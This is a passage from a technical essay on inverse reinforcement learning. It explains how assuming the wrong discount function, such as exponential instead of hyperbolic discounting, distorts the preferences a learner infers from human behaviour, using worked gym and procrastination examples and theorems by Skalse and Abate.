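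The naive agent's choices lead the learner to contradictory bounds on b. Going home implies that b is at most 17.8, but buying the membership implies that it is at least 19.0. Changing γ does not help, because no exponential agent plans to buy a membership and leave it unused.

The learner can treat one of the two actions as a mistake. With softmax noise at α = 1 and a benefit of 10, it predicts that the agent will buy by mistake about 27 per cent of the time and then almost certainly go home. With the true benefit of 30, it predicts that the agent will almost certainly buy, and then go home about once in 60,000 times. The observed actions are therefore about 16,000 times as likely if the benefit is 10. So the learner infers that the purchase was the mistake, although going home was the mistake under the agent's original plan.

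If the learner doesn't know how the agent feels about buying a membership, it can avoid the contradiction by inferring that the agent finds buying one pleasant, or at least not unpleasant, and dislikes going to the gym. Both inferences are wrong, even though together they fit both actions perfectly.

A learner could also go outside the standard model and let the agent's discount factor vary at random. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) studies borrowers whose discount factors vary this way and who have wrong beliefs about how likely each value is. They behave much like naive present-biased borrowers, and lenders offer them similar contracts, but their preferences are time-consistent. In the gym example, such an agent could have a discount factor of 0.9 on the day it buys and 0.5 on the day it is due to exercise. If it had overestimated its chances of being patient, it would buy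 and then go home, with b at 30 throughout. A learner that allows for this can recover the right benefit, but it will attribute the failure to exercise to bad luck and a forecasting error rather than to a conflict between the agent's preferences at different times.

### A perfect fit to the wrong preferences

The sophisticated agent is a harder case because its policy contains no contradiction. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 and b of at most 17.8 would act the same way. Someone checking the learner's work would find that it predicts every action correctly without assuming any noise.

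If γ is free, the same policy also fits the true benefit of 30, as long as γ is at most 16/30, or 0.533. The error is then in the discount rate instead of the reward, and the learner underestimates how much the agent values distant rewards. With γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away has a weight of about 0.001, while the agent gives it a weight of 1/11, or about 0.09.

Noisy behaviour contains more information, because the frequency of a mistake shows how bad it seems to the agent, but it still does not expose the error. To a sophisticated agent with a membership, exercising is worth −1, so with softmax noise at α = 1 it exercises about 27 per cent of the time. A learner that knows α and assumes γ = 0.9 can match this frequency exactly by solving −16 + 0.9b = −1, which gives a benefit of b = 16.7. The same estimate predicts how often the agent buys a membership. Under Skalse and Abate's definition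 of a noisy sophisticated agent, buying is worth −1, since going home is the best that the agent expects of itself afterwards, and the learner also calculates −1. With unlimited data about this gym, the learner would be certain that the benefit is 16.7 and would predict every frequency correctly.

The mistake shows up when the agent can commit in advance. Suppose someone offers it a free exercise session 30 steps from now, which it cannot cancel once booked. The agent values the session at −16/31 + 30/32, or about 0.42, so it accepts. The learner expects it to refuse, because an exponential agent that considers exercise not worth the effort today will also consider it not worth the effort at any delay.

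A learner can also miss the naive agent's contradiction if it never observes one agent making both choices. Steinhardt and Evans point out that internet services tend to have short snapshots of many people, and seldom a long record of one person. The long records that do exist mainly cover what people do online, so they might include the course notes someone read but not the exam. A learner with snapshots from the gym would see some people buying memberships and others going home without exercising. It could reasonably infer that the buyers value exercise and the others don't, even if both groups were the same naive people on different days.

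### Nine days of procrastination

Steinhardt and Evans ran inference on an example of procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, which has a utility of -1, or wait, which has a utility of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. After the deadline she can no longer get the reward. The learner is given the utilities of working and waiting, and must infer R from her choice each day.

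An agent without present bias would do this task on the first day or not at all. If the reward is worth the work, the agent gains nothing by putting it off. Alice waits eight days and does the work on the ninth.

Steinhardt and Evans compared two learners. One assumed that Alice was optimal apart from an unknown amount of softmax noise. The other also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, with an unknown k. After Alice had waited six days, the first learner was very confident that R was less than the cost of the work, meaning that she did not care about the task. The second never became confident of this, because a hyperbolic discounter who cared about the task might wait just as long.

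When Alice finished the work on the last day, the first learner's estimate of R jumped back to roughly where it had started. Its model poorly fit someone who waits for eight days and then works, so it attributed the whole sequence to a high level of noise, which made Alice's choices weak evidence of what she wanted.

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (2019), an online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan, gives a version of the model with code and numbers. The first learner assumes the agent does not discount at all, which is the exponential formula with γ = 1. Both learners start with eight equally likely values of R between 0.5 and 8, and only the lowest is too small to justify the work. Just before the deadline, the first learner assigns a probability of 0.005 to the agent doing the work at the last minute, and the second assigns about 0.2. The second learner's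 estimate is still fairly low because it also allows for the possibility that the agent is optimal and uninterested, or discounts so steeply that it would not work even on the last day.

With these priors, the average value of R starts at about 4.4, so returning to it is a large revision, from near certainty that the agent doesn't care to a belief that it probably cares a lot. The estimate may even end up close to the truth, but the learner is now wrong about how the agent behaves. An agent that chose by tossing a coin would finish most tasks within a day or two, and would still be waiting after eight days only once in 256 times. So the first learner will expect an early finish on the next task of this kind. The second learner barely changes its estimate of the noise, infers a higher R, and has good reason to expect another late finish.

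However, exponential discounters can also wait until the last day, so waiting does not prove hyperbolic discounting. Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, simulated procrastination with both exponential and time-inconsistent discounting. Whether an exponential discounter delays can depend on when the reward arrives. In Alice's task the reward follows the work, so starting early brings it forward. But if a student receives a grade on a fixed date no matter when the work was done, even an exponential discounter will want to postpone the effort for as long as possible. A learner that has the wrong date for the reward can therefore misread an exponential agent too.

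### The same task without noise

Suppose a hyperbolic agent has k = 1 per day and receives a reward of R = 2.6 one day after doing the work, and the penalty for lateness is too small to matter. Today, the agent values working now at −1 + 2.6/2 = 0.30 and working tomorrow at −1/2 + 2.6/3 = 0.37, so it waits.

| When the work happens | Today | Tomorrow | In two days | In three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
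| Value as judged today | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

The naive agent compares working today with working tomorrow, prefers tomorrow, and waits. It repeats this every day until day 9, when it does the work because waiting any longer would lose the reward.

The sophisticated agent reasons backwards from the deadline. It knows it would work on day 9. On day 8 it would wait, since it prefers working tomorrow to working today. On day 7 it would also wait, since working two days later is worth 0.32 and working immediately is worth 0.30. On day 6 it would work, since working three days later is worth only 0.27. The pattern repeats every three days, and the agent does the task on day 3.

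Suppose a learner assumes γ = 0.9 and no noise. If 0.9R is greater than 1, the task is worth doing, and an exponential agent would do it immediately. So if either agent waits on day 1, the learner infers that R is below 1.11, less than half its true value of 2.6. A learner with a free γ could keep R at 2.6 and infer that γ is below 0.385. But neither learner can account for the agent doing the work later, unless the agent was exactly indifferent all along.

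### Why more data can make the learner surer of a wrong answer

In Alice's case, a longer record made the mistake worse for most of the nine days, because the learner treats each day's choice as separate evidence about R. Under the learner's model, a person who cared about the task would put it off for a day only through a random slip, and a long run of random slips is very unlikely.

Suppose a learner considers only two values for the reward, 0.5 and the true value of 2.6, and starts with even odds. It assumes γ = 0.9 and allows for softmax noise with α = 5. It watches the naive agent, who chooses without noise. For each day before the last, the learner's model assigns waiting a probability of about 0.34 if R = 2.6 and about 0.94 if R = 0.5. Each wait therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong value, 0.5, by about 2.8. Those odds are about 460 to 1 after six days and about 3,500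 to 1 after eight.

On day 9 the person does the work, which is about 17 times more likely if R is 2.6. This lowers the odds to about 210 to 1, still in favour of the wrong answer. The learner therefore still assigns a very high probability to the task not having been worth it to the person, even though they completed it. Alice's learner avoided this conclusion only because its noise level could rise.

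Present bias pushes every one of these choices in the same direction, so its effects don't cancel out over a long record as random errors tend to. Bayesian updating then concentrates on whichever available explanation fits best, even if none of them is true. A narrow range of estimates shows that the learner has seen a lot of behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behavioural model was right.

### Why better prediction is not a cure

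The designers could also test several models and keep the one that predicts best. This might work in Alice's case if they thought to include hyperbolic discounting. A naive hyperbolic agent with little noise would quite likely produce her record of eight waits and a last-day finish, while an agent that chose by coin toss would have a 1 in 512 chance of producing it. Comparing models would not help with the sophisticated agent at the gym, because the wrong model already predicts its behavior perfectly.

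The selection can also favour the wrong model, as in Steinhardt and Evans's example of a person who does 99 days of dull work to reach a goal on day 100. Suppose one model wrongly assumes that the person likes dull work, and gives dull work a probability of 99 per cent every day, including the last. A second model has the right goal but only a rough idea of how the person works towards it, so it gives each day's actual behaviour a probability of 94 per cent. The wrong model still gives the full hundred days a higher probability, even though it gives only 1 per cent to what the person does on day 100. The right model would need about 94.6 per cent a day to match it.

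The wrong model predicts badly when circumstances change. If a short cut to the goal appears on day 50, it will predict that the person carries on with the dull work. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward and making a special effort to get those right. For Alice, that would be the prediction for the last day. A model in which she doesn't care about the task predicts her first eight choices correctly but misses the ninth, which shows that she does care. The suggestion is sensible, but it requires knowing beforehand which choices are revealing, and therefore having some idea of what the person might want.

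Steinhardt and Evans doubt that even unlimited tests in new situations would be enough. They imagine a smoker, Bob, who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is sure he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking would pass many such tests and, in their view, still be wrong. The gym case is a little easier, because the agent's response to an offer of a binding booking does distinguish the right explanation from the wrong one. But ordinary records may not include such an offer.

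Predictions can also improve considerably without much change in the inferred reward. Kim and colleagues replaced the usual assumption of unlimited foresight with a model in which people look ahead by different amounts in different situations. They tested it on people crossing a simulated road and overtaking cars on a simulated highway. On unseen episodes, the share of actions the model predicted correctly rose from 55 to 65 per cent for crossing and from 63 to 72 per cent for overtaking, but the reward function it learned was consistent with the one from the standard method. These tasks involve planning over seconds, and the experiment did not test hyperbolic discounting, so it provides little evidence about how often a wrong discount function distorts the reward. It does suggest that designers cannot use improvements in prediction to measure improvements in the accuracy of the inferred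 reward.

### When the mismatch does no harm

The learner's assumption about discounting doesn't affect what it infers from choices that involve no delay. If a person picks a favourite photograph from a display, every option pays off immediately and has a weight of 1 under any discount function.

The mismatch is also harmless when all the options arrive after the same delay, as when someone chooses between dishes for tomorrow's dinner. The discount function multiplies every option's value by the same number, so their order doesn't change. If choices are noisy, a wrong weight makes the learner slightly overestimate or underestimate how carefully the person chooses, but the learner still ranks the dishes correctly.

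A third safe case is a single decision with an immediate cost and a benefit after one fixed delay. Only the discount weight at that delay matters, and a learner with a free γ can match it, although it needs other evidence to separate the weight from the size of the benefit. The γ it finds is valid only for that delay. For a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 per day, a delay of one day gives γ = 0.5, while a delay of 30 days gives γ of about 0.89. A learner that applies the one-day figure to a benefit 30 days away will greatly underestimate how much the agent values it.

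Large stakes also help the learner avoid mistakes. If the benefit of exercise were 40 instead of 30, all three hyperbolic agents would buy a membership and use it, just as an exponential agent would. With γ fixed at 0.9 and the whole policy observed, the learner misjudges a naive or sophisticated agent only if the true benefit is between about 17.8 and 32.

For a resolute agent the corresponding range is narrower, from about 17.8 to 27. A resolute agent never abandons a plan, which removes the contradictions, but it still weighs delays hyperbolically when it makes the plan. With a benefit of 25, it would decide at the start that the gym was not worth it, and the learner would infer that the benefit was below 19. In the nine-day task with R = 2.6, a resolute agent would plan on day 1 to work on day 2, and would do so. By then the learner with γ = 0.9 would have concluded from the first day's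 wait that R was below 1.11.

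## How large the error can be

In the gym example, a learner that assumed exponential discounting put the benefit of exercise at 16.7 when the agent valued it at 30. The designers had told the learner all the other rewards, which limited the error because it had only one number to infer. A learner that has to infer a whole reward function can go wrong in many more ways, and Skalse and Abate have published theorems about how large the error can be. They start with a seemingly minor mistake, in which the person and the learner's model both discount exponentially but at slightly different rates.

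### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

The theorems depend on potential shaping, a way to change an agent's rewards without changing what it does. It uses a function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. When action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the reward changes from R₁ to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives γ times a state's potential when it enters that state and loses the full potential when it leaves. Suppose γ is 0.99 and one state has a potential of 1,000 while all the others have zero. The agent gets an extra 990 for entering that state and loses 1,000 on the next step, when it leaves. At the moment of entry, the loss is one step away, so it is discounted to 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 and exactly cancels the gain.

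The same thing happens along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … through the environment. The extra rewards add up to

Σ γ^t [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀)

because each later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, both times with the same weight. Only the potential of the starting state is left. The agent can't change where it starts, so every plan gains or loses the same amount and the ranking of the plans stays the same. Softmax noise makes no difference, since softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between the values of the actions.

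Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described potential shaping in 1999. Engineers use it to give a program extra reward during training without changing which policy is best. In IRL, it means no amount of data can distinguish R₁ from R₂. This is harmless as long as everyone uses the same γ, because both reward functions then rank all policies in the same order.

### The same loan at a different rate

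Now suppose someone plans with the altered rewards and a γ of 0.98. Entering the state still brings 990, but the 1,000 subtracted afterwards now counts for only 980, so each visit brings an undeserved gain of 10.

In general, if the shaping uses γ₁ and the planner uses γ₂, the value of a path changes by

−Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂) Σ γ₂^t Φ(sₜ₊₁)

The first term is again the same for every path from a given start. The second depends on which states the agent visits, so it can change the agent's choices. This second term is the gap between the two rates multiplied by the potentials, which can be arbitrarily large. If the rates differ by only 0.0001, a potential of 100,000 produces the same gain of 10.

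Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with an environment of three states, where the agent can go straight from the start to the end or stop at a middle state on the way. Suppose, for example, that the direct route has a reward of 5 and the detour has a reward of 0. Adding the loan to the middle state means that the agent gains 990 on the way in and loses 1,000 on the way out. A person with a γ of 0.99 takes the direct route with or without the loan, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which of the two reward functions they have. But a system that plans for this person with a γ of 0.98 values the detour at 10 when the loan is there, so it would take the detour with the loan and the direct route without it.

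### A nearly right discount rate

Skalse and Abate (2023) generalised this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that, under each of the three standard behavioural models, a learner with the wrong γ is not guaranteed to find a reward function that has the same optimal policies as the true one. The result holds in every environment where the choice of action affects what happens next in at least one state. The proof requires only that potential shaping does not change the behaviour the model predicts, which is true of nearly any model with exponential discounting.

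Other mistakes in the model are much less serious. A softmax learner can have a completely wrong value for the noise parameter α and still recover the correct ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate also give an exact condition for a softmax learner to be sure of finding the right optimal policies. The person's mistakes can follow any pattern, provided they take every action at least occasionally and, in every state, most often take the action that is best at the learner's γ.

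Hyperbolic agents do not meet this condition. A noisy agent with a gym membership, whether naive or sophisticated, usually goes home, although exercising is the best action for an agent with the same rewards and a γ of 0.9.

The 2023 results use an all-or-nothing standard. A learned reward function fails whether it leads to one slightly different choice or reverses every preference. Skalse and Abate presumed that if the learner's γ was close to the person's, the learned optimal policies would at least be similar to the true ones. They recommended checking this with a measure of distance between reward functions, and published the results of that check in 2024.

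### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Treating two reward functions as lists of numbers and taking the straight-line distance between them can be a very misleading measure of how much they differ. Doubling all of a person's rewards can produce a large distance without changing any of their preferences. If the rewards are all tiny, reversing the sign of every one produces only a small distance, even though it reverses all of the person's preferences.

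Skalse and Abate instead use a STARC distance (short for standardised reward comparison), which Skalse had developed with several colleagues. The calculation first removes the differences that don't affect preferences:

1. Take all the versions of a reward function that differ only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Keep the version with the smallest sum of squares.
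2. Rescale that version so that, as a list of numbers, it has a length of 1.
3. Do the same for the other reward function, take the straight-line distance between the two results, and halve it.

The distance ranges from 0, when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. If the distance is small, the loss from pursuing one reward function instead of the other is always small compared with the difference between the best and the worst policy. If the distance is large, the loss is large for some policies.

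A useful reference point is 0.5, the distance from any reward function with some preferences to one with none. A learner that ignored its data and always reported that people care about nothing would therefore never be more than 0.5 away from the truth. Skalse and Abate describe reward functions 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal, meaning almost unrelated, but under their formula that distance corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal reward functions are about 0.71 apart.

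### No guarantee below 0.5

To state the theorem, let g be the process that turns the person's rewards into behaviour, and f the learner's model of that process. A person with the true reward function R* shows the policy g(R*), and the learner settles on some reward function R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to g if every such R_h is within ε of R*, whatever R* is. To exclude odd cases, they also require that the learner stay within ε when its model is correct, and that the person never behave in a way the model rules out.

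Suppose f and g are the same standard model, except that f uses the wrong γ. Skalse and Abate proved that f is then not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, however close the two values of γ are. This holds whether one judges the result by the learner's γ, the person's γ or some other value.

The proof uses two people who both have a γ of 0.99 and whose rewards consist entirely of loans. The first receives 990 for entering a certain state and pays 1,000 for leaving it. The second pays 990 for entering and receives 1,000 for leaving. At their own discount rate, both are indifferent between all policies, so they behave identically and the learner must draw the same conclusion about both.

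At a γ of 0.98, however, the first person should visit the state as much as possible and the second should avoid it. Their reward functions rank all policies in opposite orders, so they are a distance of 1 apart, and no single answer can be closer than 0.5 to both. An error can also arise if we judge by the person's γ instead, because the learner can add loans to its answer that cancel at its own γ but not at the person's, without making the fit any worse.

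The result doesn't depend on the odd test case of people who are indifferent to everything. Adding a large enough loan to one person's ordinary rewards and the reverse loan to another's brings the distance between the two as close to 1 as we like.

The finding is a problem for designers because nobody knows a person's γ exactly. Skalse and Abate note that estimates of human discount rates vary fairly widely and researchers tend to choose γ somewhat arbitrarily.

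### A learner with the correct hyperbolic model

Giving the learner the correct discount function would remove the misspecification, but Skalse and Abate show in their paper on non-exponential discounting that the ambiguity would remain, even with unlimited data and knowledge of whether the person is naive, sophisticated or resolute.

They first work out exactly what such a learner can find out about naive and sophisticated agents with softmax noise. Since softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between the values of actions in the same state, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when

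Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for every state s and action a, where Q is the value that the naive or sophisticated agent attaches to the action. This is the hyperbolic counterpart of potential shaping. For any choice of Φ, a reward function with this property exists, and one can construct it by working backwards from the end of the task. There is no simple formula for it, as there is in the exponential case. Skalse and Abate did not get an equally exact result for resolute agents, whose choices can depend on how much time has passed.

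The ambiguity is harmless if a system only needs to predict what the person will do in the same environment. It causes trouble when the system combines the learned rewards with a different discount function. A designer might want to do this, for example, to make consistent long-term plans for a person who keeps abandoning their own.

In the gym example, the agent gives a reward one step away half its full weight. Suppose the reward for buying a membership rises by 12, and the reward for whatever the agent does next, whether exercising or going home, falls by 24. At the moment of purchase, the later loss counts for 12 and cancels the gain.

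| | Original rewards | Altered rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | 11 |
| Exercising | −16 | −40 |
| Going home with a membership | 0 | −24 |
| Benefit after exercising | 30 | 30 |
| Hyperbolic value at the start of buying and exercising | 1 | 1 |
| Hyperbolic value at the start of buying and going home | −1 | −1 |
| Advantage of exercising over going home, once the agent has a membership | −1 | −1 |
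| Exponential value at the start of buying and exercising, γ = 0.9 | 8.9 | −0.7 |

Going home without a membership is worth 0 throughout. Every comparison that matters to the hyperbolic agent is the same in both columns, so the agent behaves the same way, including any noise in its choices. A system that plans with a γ of 0.9 would send the agent to exercise under the original rewards and straight home under the altered ones. The agent's behaviour at the gym cannot show which plan is right.

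Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen for any true reward function, in nearly every environment that is certain to end within a fixed number of steps. The environment only needs one state, other than the end, that the agent can make more or less likely by its choice of action. The person's and the planner's discount functions must also differ in the ratio d(1)/d(0), the share of a reward's weight that remains after the first step of delay. This ratio is 1/2 for the agent at the gym and γ for an exponential planner, so the theorem covers every γ except 0.5.

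The first step matters because the loan lasts for one step. If the two discount functions agree on the first step but differ at some longer delay, a longer loan has the same effect, although Skalse and Abate prove this only for some environments. In their example, the agent either stops at once or enters a corridor with no further choices. Suppose we add a reward of 1 for stopping and a reward of 10 at the ninth step of the corridor. With d(t) = 1/(1 + t), a reward nine steps away has a weight of 1/10, so the two added rewards have equal value and cancel out. With exponential discounting and a γ of 0.5, the added 10 is worth only about 0.02.

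### An exponential model fitted to a hyperbolic agent

Neither set of results covers the case where a learner assumes exponential discounting but the person discounts hyperbolically. In 2024, Skalse and Abate asked whether their theorem about a wrong γ has a hyperbolic counterpart. Their later paper on non-exponential discounting again leaves misspecified discount functions to future work.

The earlier proof partly shows how large the error can be. Two hyperbolic people, one with the original gym rewards and one with the altered rewards, behave identically, so an exponential learner draws the same conclusion about both. But judged with a γ of 0.9, the first person should buy a membership and exercise, while the second should go home at once, so the learner must be wrong about at least one of them.

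Larger loans make the disagreement worse. If one person's rewards contain a very large loan and the other's contain the reverse, then at a γ of 0.9 the two reward functions rank almost all policies in opposite orders. The distance between them is nearly 1, so the learner's answer must be at least about 0.5 from one of them. In the worst case, assuming the wrong kind of discounting is at least as bad as having a slightly wrong γ. This argument doesn't show how large the error is for people with ordinary rewards.

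### How much the worst cases matter

All these theorems concern guarantees, which a single counterexample can defeat. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a learner could fail their test and still come close to the truth for most reward functions. Their longer paper on identifiability and misspecification cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. The theorems don't rule out such gradual improvement in ordinary cases.

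The counterexamples for a slightly wrong γ also need very large potentials. If no potential is larger than 10 and the two values of γ differ by 0.01, the distortion is at most 0.1 for each visit to a state. Under such a limit, the 2023 presumption that a nearly right γ does little harm looks reasonable, at least when the person's preferences are not close to a tie. A Bayesian learner whose prior favours small rewards would not infer a gain of 990 followed by a loss of 1,000 without evidence in the data.

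But some people's true rewards may include large gains offset by large later losses. Someone who buys on credit gets something now and pays for it later, and a heavy drinker exchanges a pleasant evening for a bad morning. When the gain and the loss nearly cancel, a small change in discounting can decide whether the whole plan is worthwhile. Present bias also does the most damage in these choices, so a learner that has to interpret them can't assume that large offsetting rewards are rare.

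Restricting the learner to the right kind of reward function can help. Skalse and Abate give the example of reward functions that reward only a single transition between states. Potential shaping cannot turn one of these into another, and Skalse and Abate say that the discount rate then no longer affects which policies are optimal. However, it still can when the faster route to the reward is less certain. Suppose one route leads to the reward at once, but only half the time, and another always leads to it but takes five steps longer. An agent with a γ of 0.9 prefers the slow route, because 0.9⁵ is about 0.59, which is more than 0.5. An agent with a γ of 0.8 prefers the gamble, because 0.8⁵ is only about 0.33.

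A more common restriction lets the reward depend on the state and action but not on the next state. This doesn't help, because potential shaping is still possible using the average potential of the possible next states. Any restriction must also include the person's true reward function, and designers usually can't check that it does. Skalse and Abate show that if the true reward function very probably belongs to some set, and the learner always picks from that set when it can, then robustness within the set is enough for a good result with high probability. They suggest simple reward functions as one such set, but don't prove that these are safe from a wrong γ.

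The STARC distance is a demanding standard. Skalse and Abate prove that a softmax learner with the correct γ can't guarantee any distance below 1 if its estimate of the person's policy is even slightly off, as any estimate from a finite sample will be. A person who very slightly prefers one option behaves almost exactly like a person who very slightly prefers the other, so a small sampling error can make the learner confuse the two. Failing this test therefore doesn't show that a model is unusually bad. But sampling error shrinks as the data grow, and for any particular person with some real preferences, a learner with the correct model will eventually rank policies correctly, while more data won't correct the error caused by a wrong discount rate.

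### When small errors in the model stay small

Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They give conditions under which a small error in the model of the person leads to only a small error in the inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate criticise these conditions. One condition is that a single reward function fits the data best, which they say is false in most real cases. Many of the results also require strong log-concavity, which roughly means that the learner's measure of fit has one peak and falls steeply from it in every direction, so a small error in the model can move the peak only a little. Skalse and Abate call this condition opaque and point out that Hong and his co-authors leave open whether it usually holds.

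They also object that Hong and his co-authors measure error by the straight-line distance between reward functions, which can be small even when preferences are completely reversed. They say Hong and his co-authors acknowledge these limitations in the 2022 paper.

Potential shaping explains why the two pairs of conclusions differ so much. If the learner may choose any reward function, it can add shaping terms of any size without affecting the fit, so many reward functions fit equally well. If the learner has to estimate only a few parameters, and no combination of changes to them is equivalent to adding a shaping term, there may be a single best fit, and the hopeful result becomes plausible.

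The original gym problem, in which the benefit of exercise was the only unknown, is a case of this kind. Suppose an exponential agent has a γ of 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.89. Once the agent has a membership, exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11 to it. The learner can match how often the agent exercises by solving −16 + 0.89b = 11 for the benefit b. This gives about 30.3 instead of 30, so the small error in γ produces a small error in the reward.

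With the hyperbolic agent, the restriction to one unknown still rules out loans, but the model's error is no longer small. With α = 1 and the true benefit of 30, the learner's model predicts that an agent with a membership will exercise almost every time, whereas the hyperbolic agent usually goes home. A result about small model errors therefore does not apply here.

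## Whether the discounting can be inferred together with the preferences

A learner could estimate the discount function together with the rewards instead of assuming one. Whether this works depends on the behaviour it observes. Some behaviour fits almost any discount function if the learner adjusts the rewards to match, while other behaviour rules out most discount functions.

### A dinner tonight or a concert in three days

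Suppose Maya can have dinner at a restaurant tonight or go to a concert in three days, and is exactly indifferent between them. If the dinner is worth A to her and the concert is worth B, then

A = d(3) · B

The learner has one equation and two unknowns. The concert might be worth twice as much as the dinner, with d(3) = 0.5, or a quarter more, with d(3) = 0.8. The two might also be worth the same, if Maya does not discount over three days.

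An ordinary choice contains even less information. If Maya goes to dinner, she may like the dinner more or she may just be impatient. If she waits for the concert, the learner can conclude that she values the concert more, because the delay can only have counted against it.

Choices without delay would show how much she likes each event. Suppose they show that she values the concert twice as much as the dinner, so d(3) must be 0.5. All three standard discount functions can produce that weight, but they differ widely at longer delays.

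| Discount function | Weight after 3 days | Weight after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.794 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.515, δ = 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Under the exponential function, Maya would wait 30 days only for an event about 1,000 times as good as the dinner. The event would have to be 11 times as good under the hyperbolic function and 2.6 times as good under the quasi-hyperbolic one. A few choices at different delays would therefore reveal the shape of her discount curve.

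Experiments with Vancouver students found that discount curves measured on one day poorly predict whether people keep to their plans. To learn whether she keeps to hers, the learner needs to see her make the same choice twice. Suppose she chooses today between a dinner on day 30 and a concert on day 33, and chooses again on day 30. If she picks the concert today but the dinner on day 30, no values of A and B will make her choices fit an exponential discounter who makes no errors.

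The reversal also narrows down her preferences. If she is a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1/3, her advance choice implies that the concert is worth more than 12/11 times as much to her as the dinner, and her later choice implies that it is worth less than twice as much. So the learner can tell that she values the concert more, even though she went to the dinner. This assumes that her tastes and circumstances did not change during the month.

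### Why ordinary records fit any discount factor

Most records of behaviour don't contain such pairs of choices. Economists study this harder case with dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person repeatedly picks one of a few actions and each action affects what happens later. They infer the person's utilities from how often the person chooses each action in each situation. This is almost the same problem as IRL with softmax noise.

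Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2025), in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, trace the main negative result to John Rust in 1994 and to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. In the standard model, the data do not determine the discount factor. Once the economist picks a discount factor, the data determine the utilities, apart from an arbitrary baseline, but a different discount factor with different utilities fits equally well. *Identifying the discount factor* (2020) concludes from this that, without extra restrictions, no data on people's choices could prove such a model wrong.

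The gym example shows why. With softmax noise at α = 1, the hyperbolic agent with a membership exercises about 27 per cent of the time. The log odds of exercising are then −1, which under this model is the value of exercising minus the value of going home. If the learner knows that the later benefit is worth 30, but doesn't know the immediate reward c of exercising or the weight w that the agent gives to the next step, it can conclude only that c + 30w = −1.

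| Weight w on the next step | Immediate reward c that fits | Value of exercising if a system plans with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −4 | 23 |
| 0.5 (the true weight) | −16 | 11 |
| 0.9 | −28 | −1 |

Every row gives the agent a 27 per cent chance of exercising. But a system that planned with a γ of 0.9 would send the agent to exercise in the first two rows and home in the third.

In a longer task, the learner can fit the observed behavior with any discount factor by working backwards from the end. At each step, it calculates what the future is worth after each action, then sets the immediate rewards to whatever values produce the observed action frequencies. The rewards are ambiguous even when the learner knows the discount function, and not knowing it adds to that ambiguity.

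### Changing the future without changing the present

Suppose an insurer now offers the agent a bonus worth 2, payable one step after exercising, and the agent starts to exercise 50 per cent of the time. The logarithm of the odds has risen from −1 to 0, so the bonus must have added 1 to the value of exercising. Since 2w = 1, the weight w is 0.5, and c must be −16. The agent would have exercised 31 per cent of the time with a weight of 0.1, and 69 per cent with a weight of 0.9.

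This calculation assumes that something the learner can observe affects future rewards but not present ones, which economists call an exclusion restriction. Mahajan and colleagues give the example of a free coffee promised after ten purchases. The promise gives people a reason to buy coffee today, but only if they care about later rewards, and it does not change how today's coffee tastes.

The learner also has to know how much the bonus is worth to the agent. In the model of Mahajan and colleagues, it infers this from choices in the last period, when there is no future left to discount.

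*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) proved that an exclusion restriction reduces the possible discount factors to a finite set, which may still contain several values. For example, suppose an offer adds 10 to the reward one step from now and subtracts 10 from the reward after that. To an exponential discounter the offer is worth 10γ − 10γ², which is 1.6 whether γ is 0.2 or 0.8. A very impatient person gives little weight to the later loss, while for a patient person the loss offsets most of the gain. To tell them apart, the learner would need to see the response to a different offer.

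Like a bonus, a deadline can help separate an agent's discounting from its preferences. Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, showed that when a task has a fixed end, changes in a sophisticated agent's choices over time can determine both its discounting and its utilities. In the nine-day procrastination task, for example, working is equally unpleasant every day, but the number of days left falls. If Alice behaves differently near the deadline, the change must come from how she weighs the future.

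### Separating present bias from ordinary impatience

A learner can separate a quasi-hyperbolic discounter's present bias (β) from their ordinary impatience (δ) only if it sees how they respond to the same reward at different delays. Suppose a payment will arrive in period 3 regardless of what the person does. They give it a weight of βδ² in period 1 and βδ in period 2. With Laibson's illustrative numbers (δ = 0.95 and βδ = 0.5), these weights are 0.475 and 0.5. An exponential discounter with a discount factor γ of 0.5 also gives the payment a weight of 0.5 in period 2, but only 0.25 in period 1.

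Most later rewards depend on what the person does in between, so the learner must also infer how the person expects to behave. Mahajan and colleagues show that this inference differs greatly between sophisticated and naive people. Choices in period 2 reveal the product βδ for both. In period 1, a sophisticated person expects to apply this same product in period 2, so the learner knows that person's forecast of their own behaviour and only δ remains unknown.

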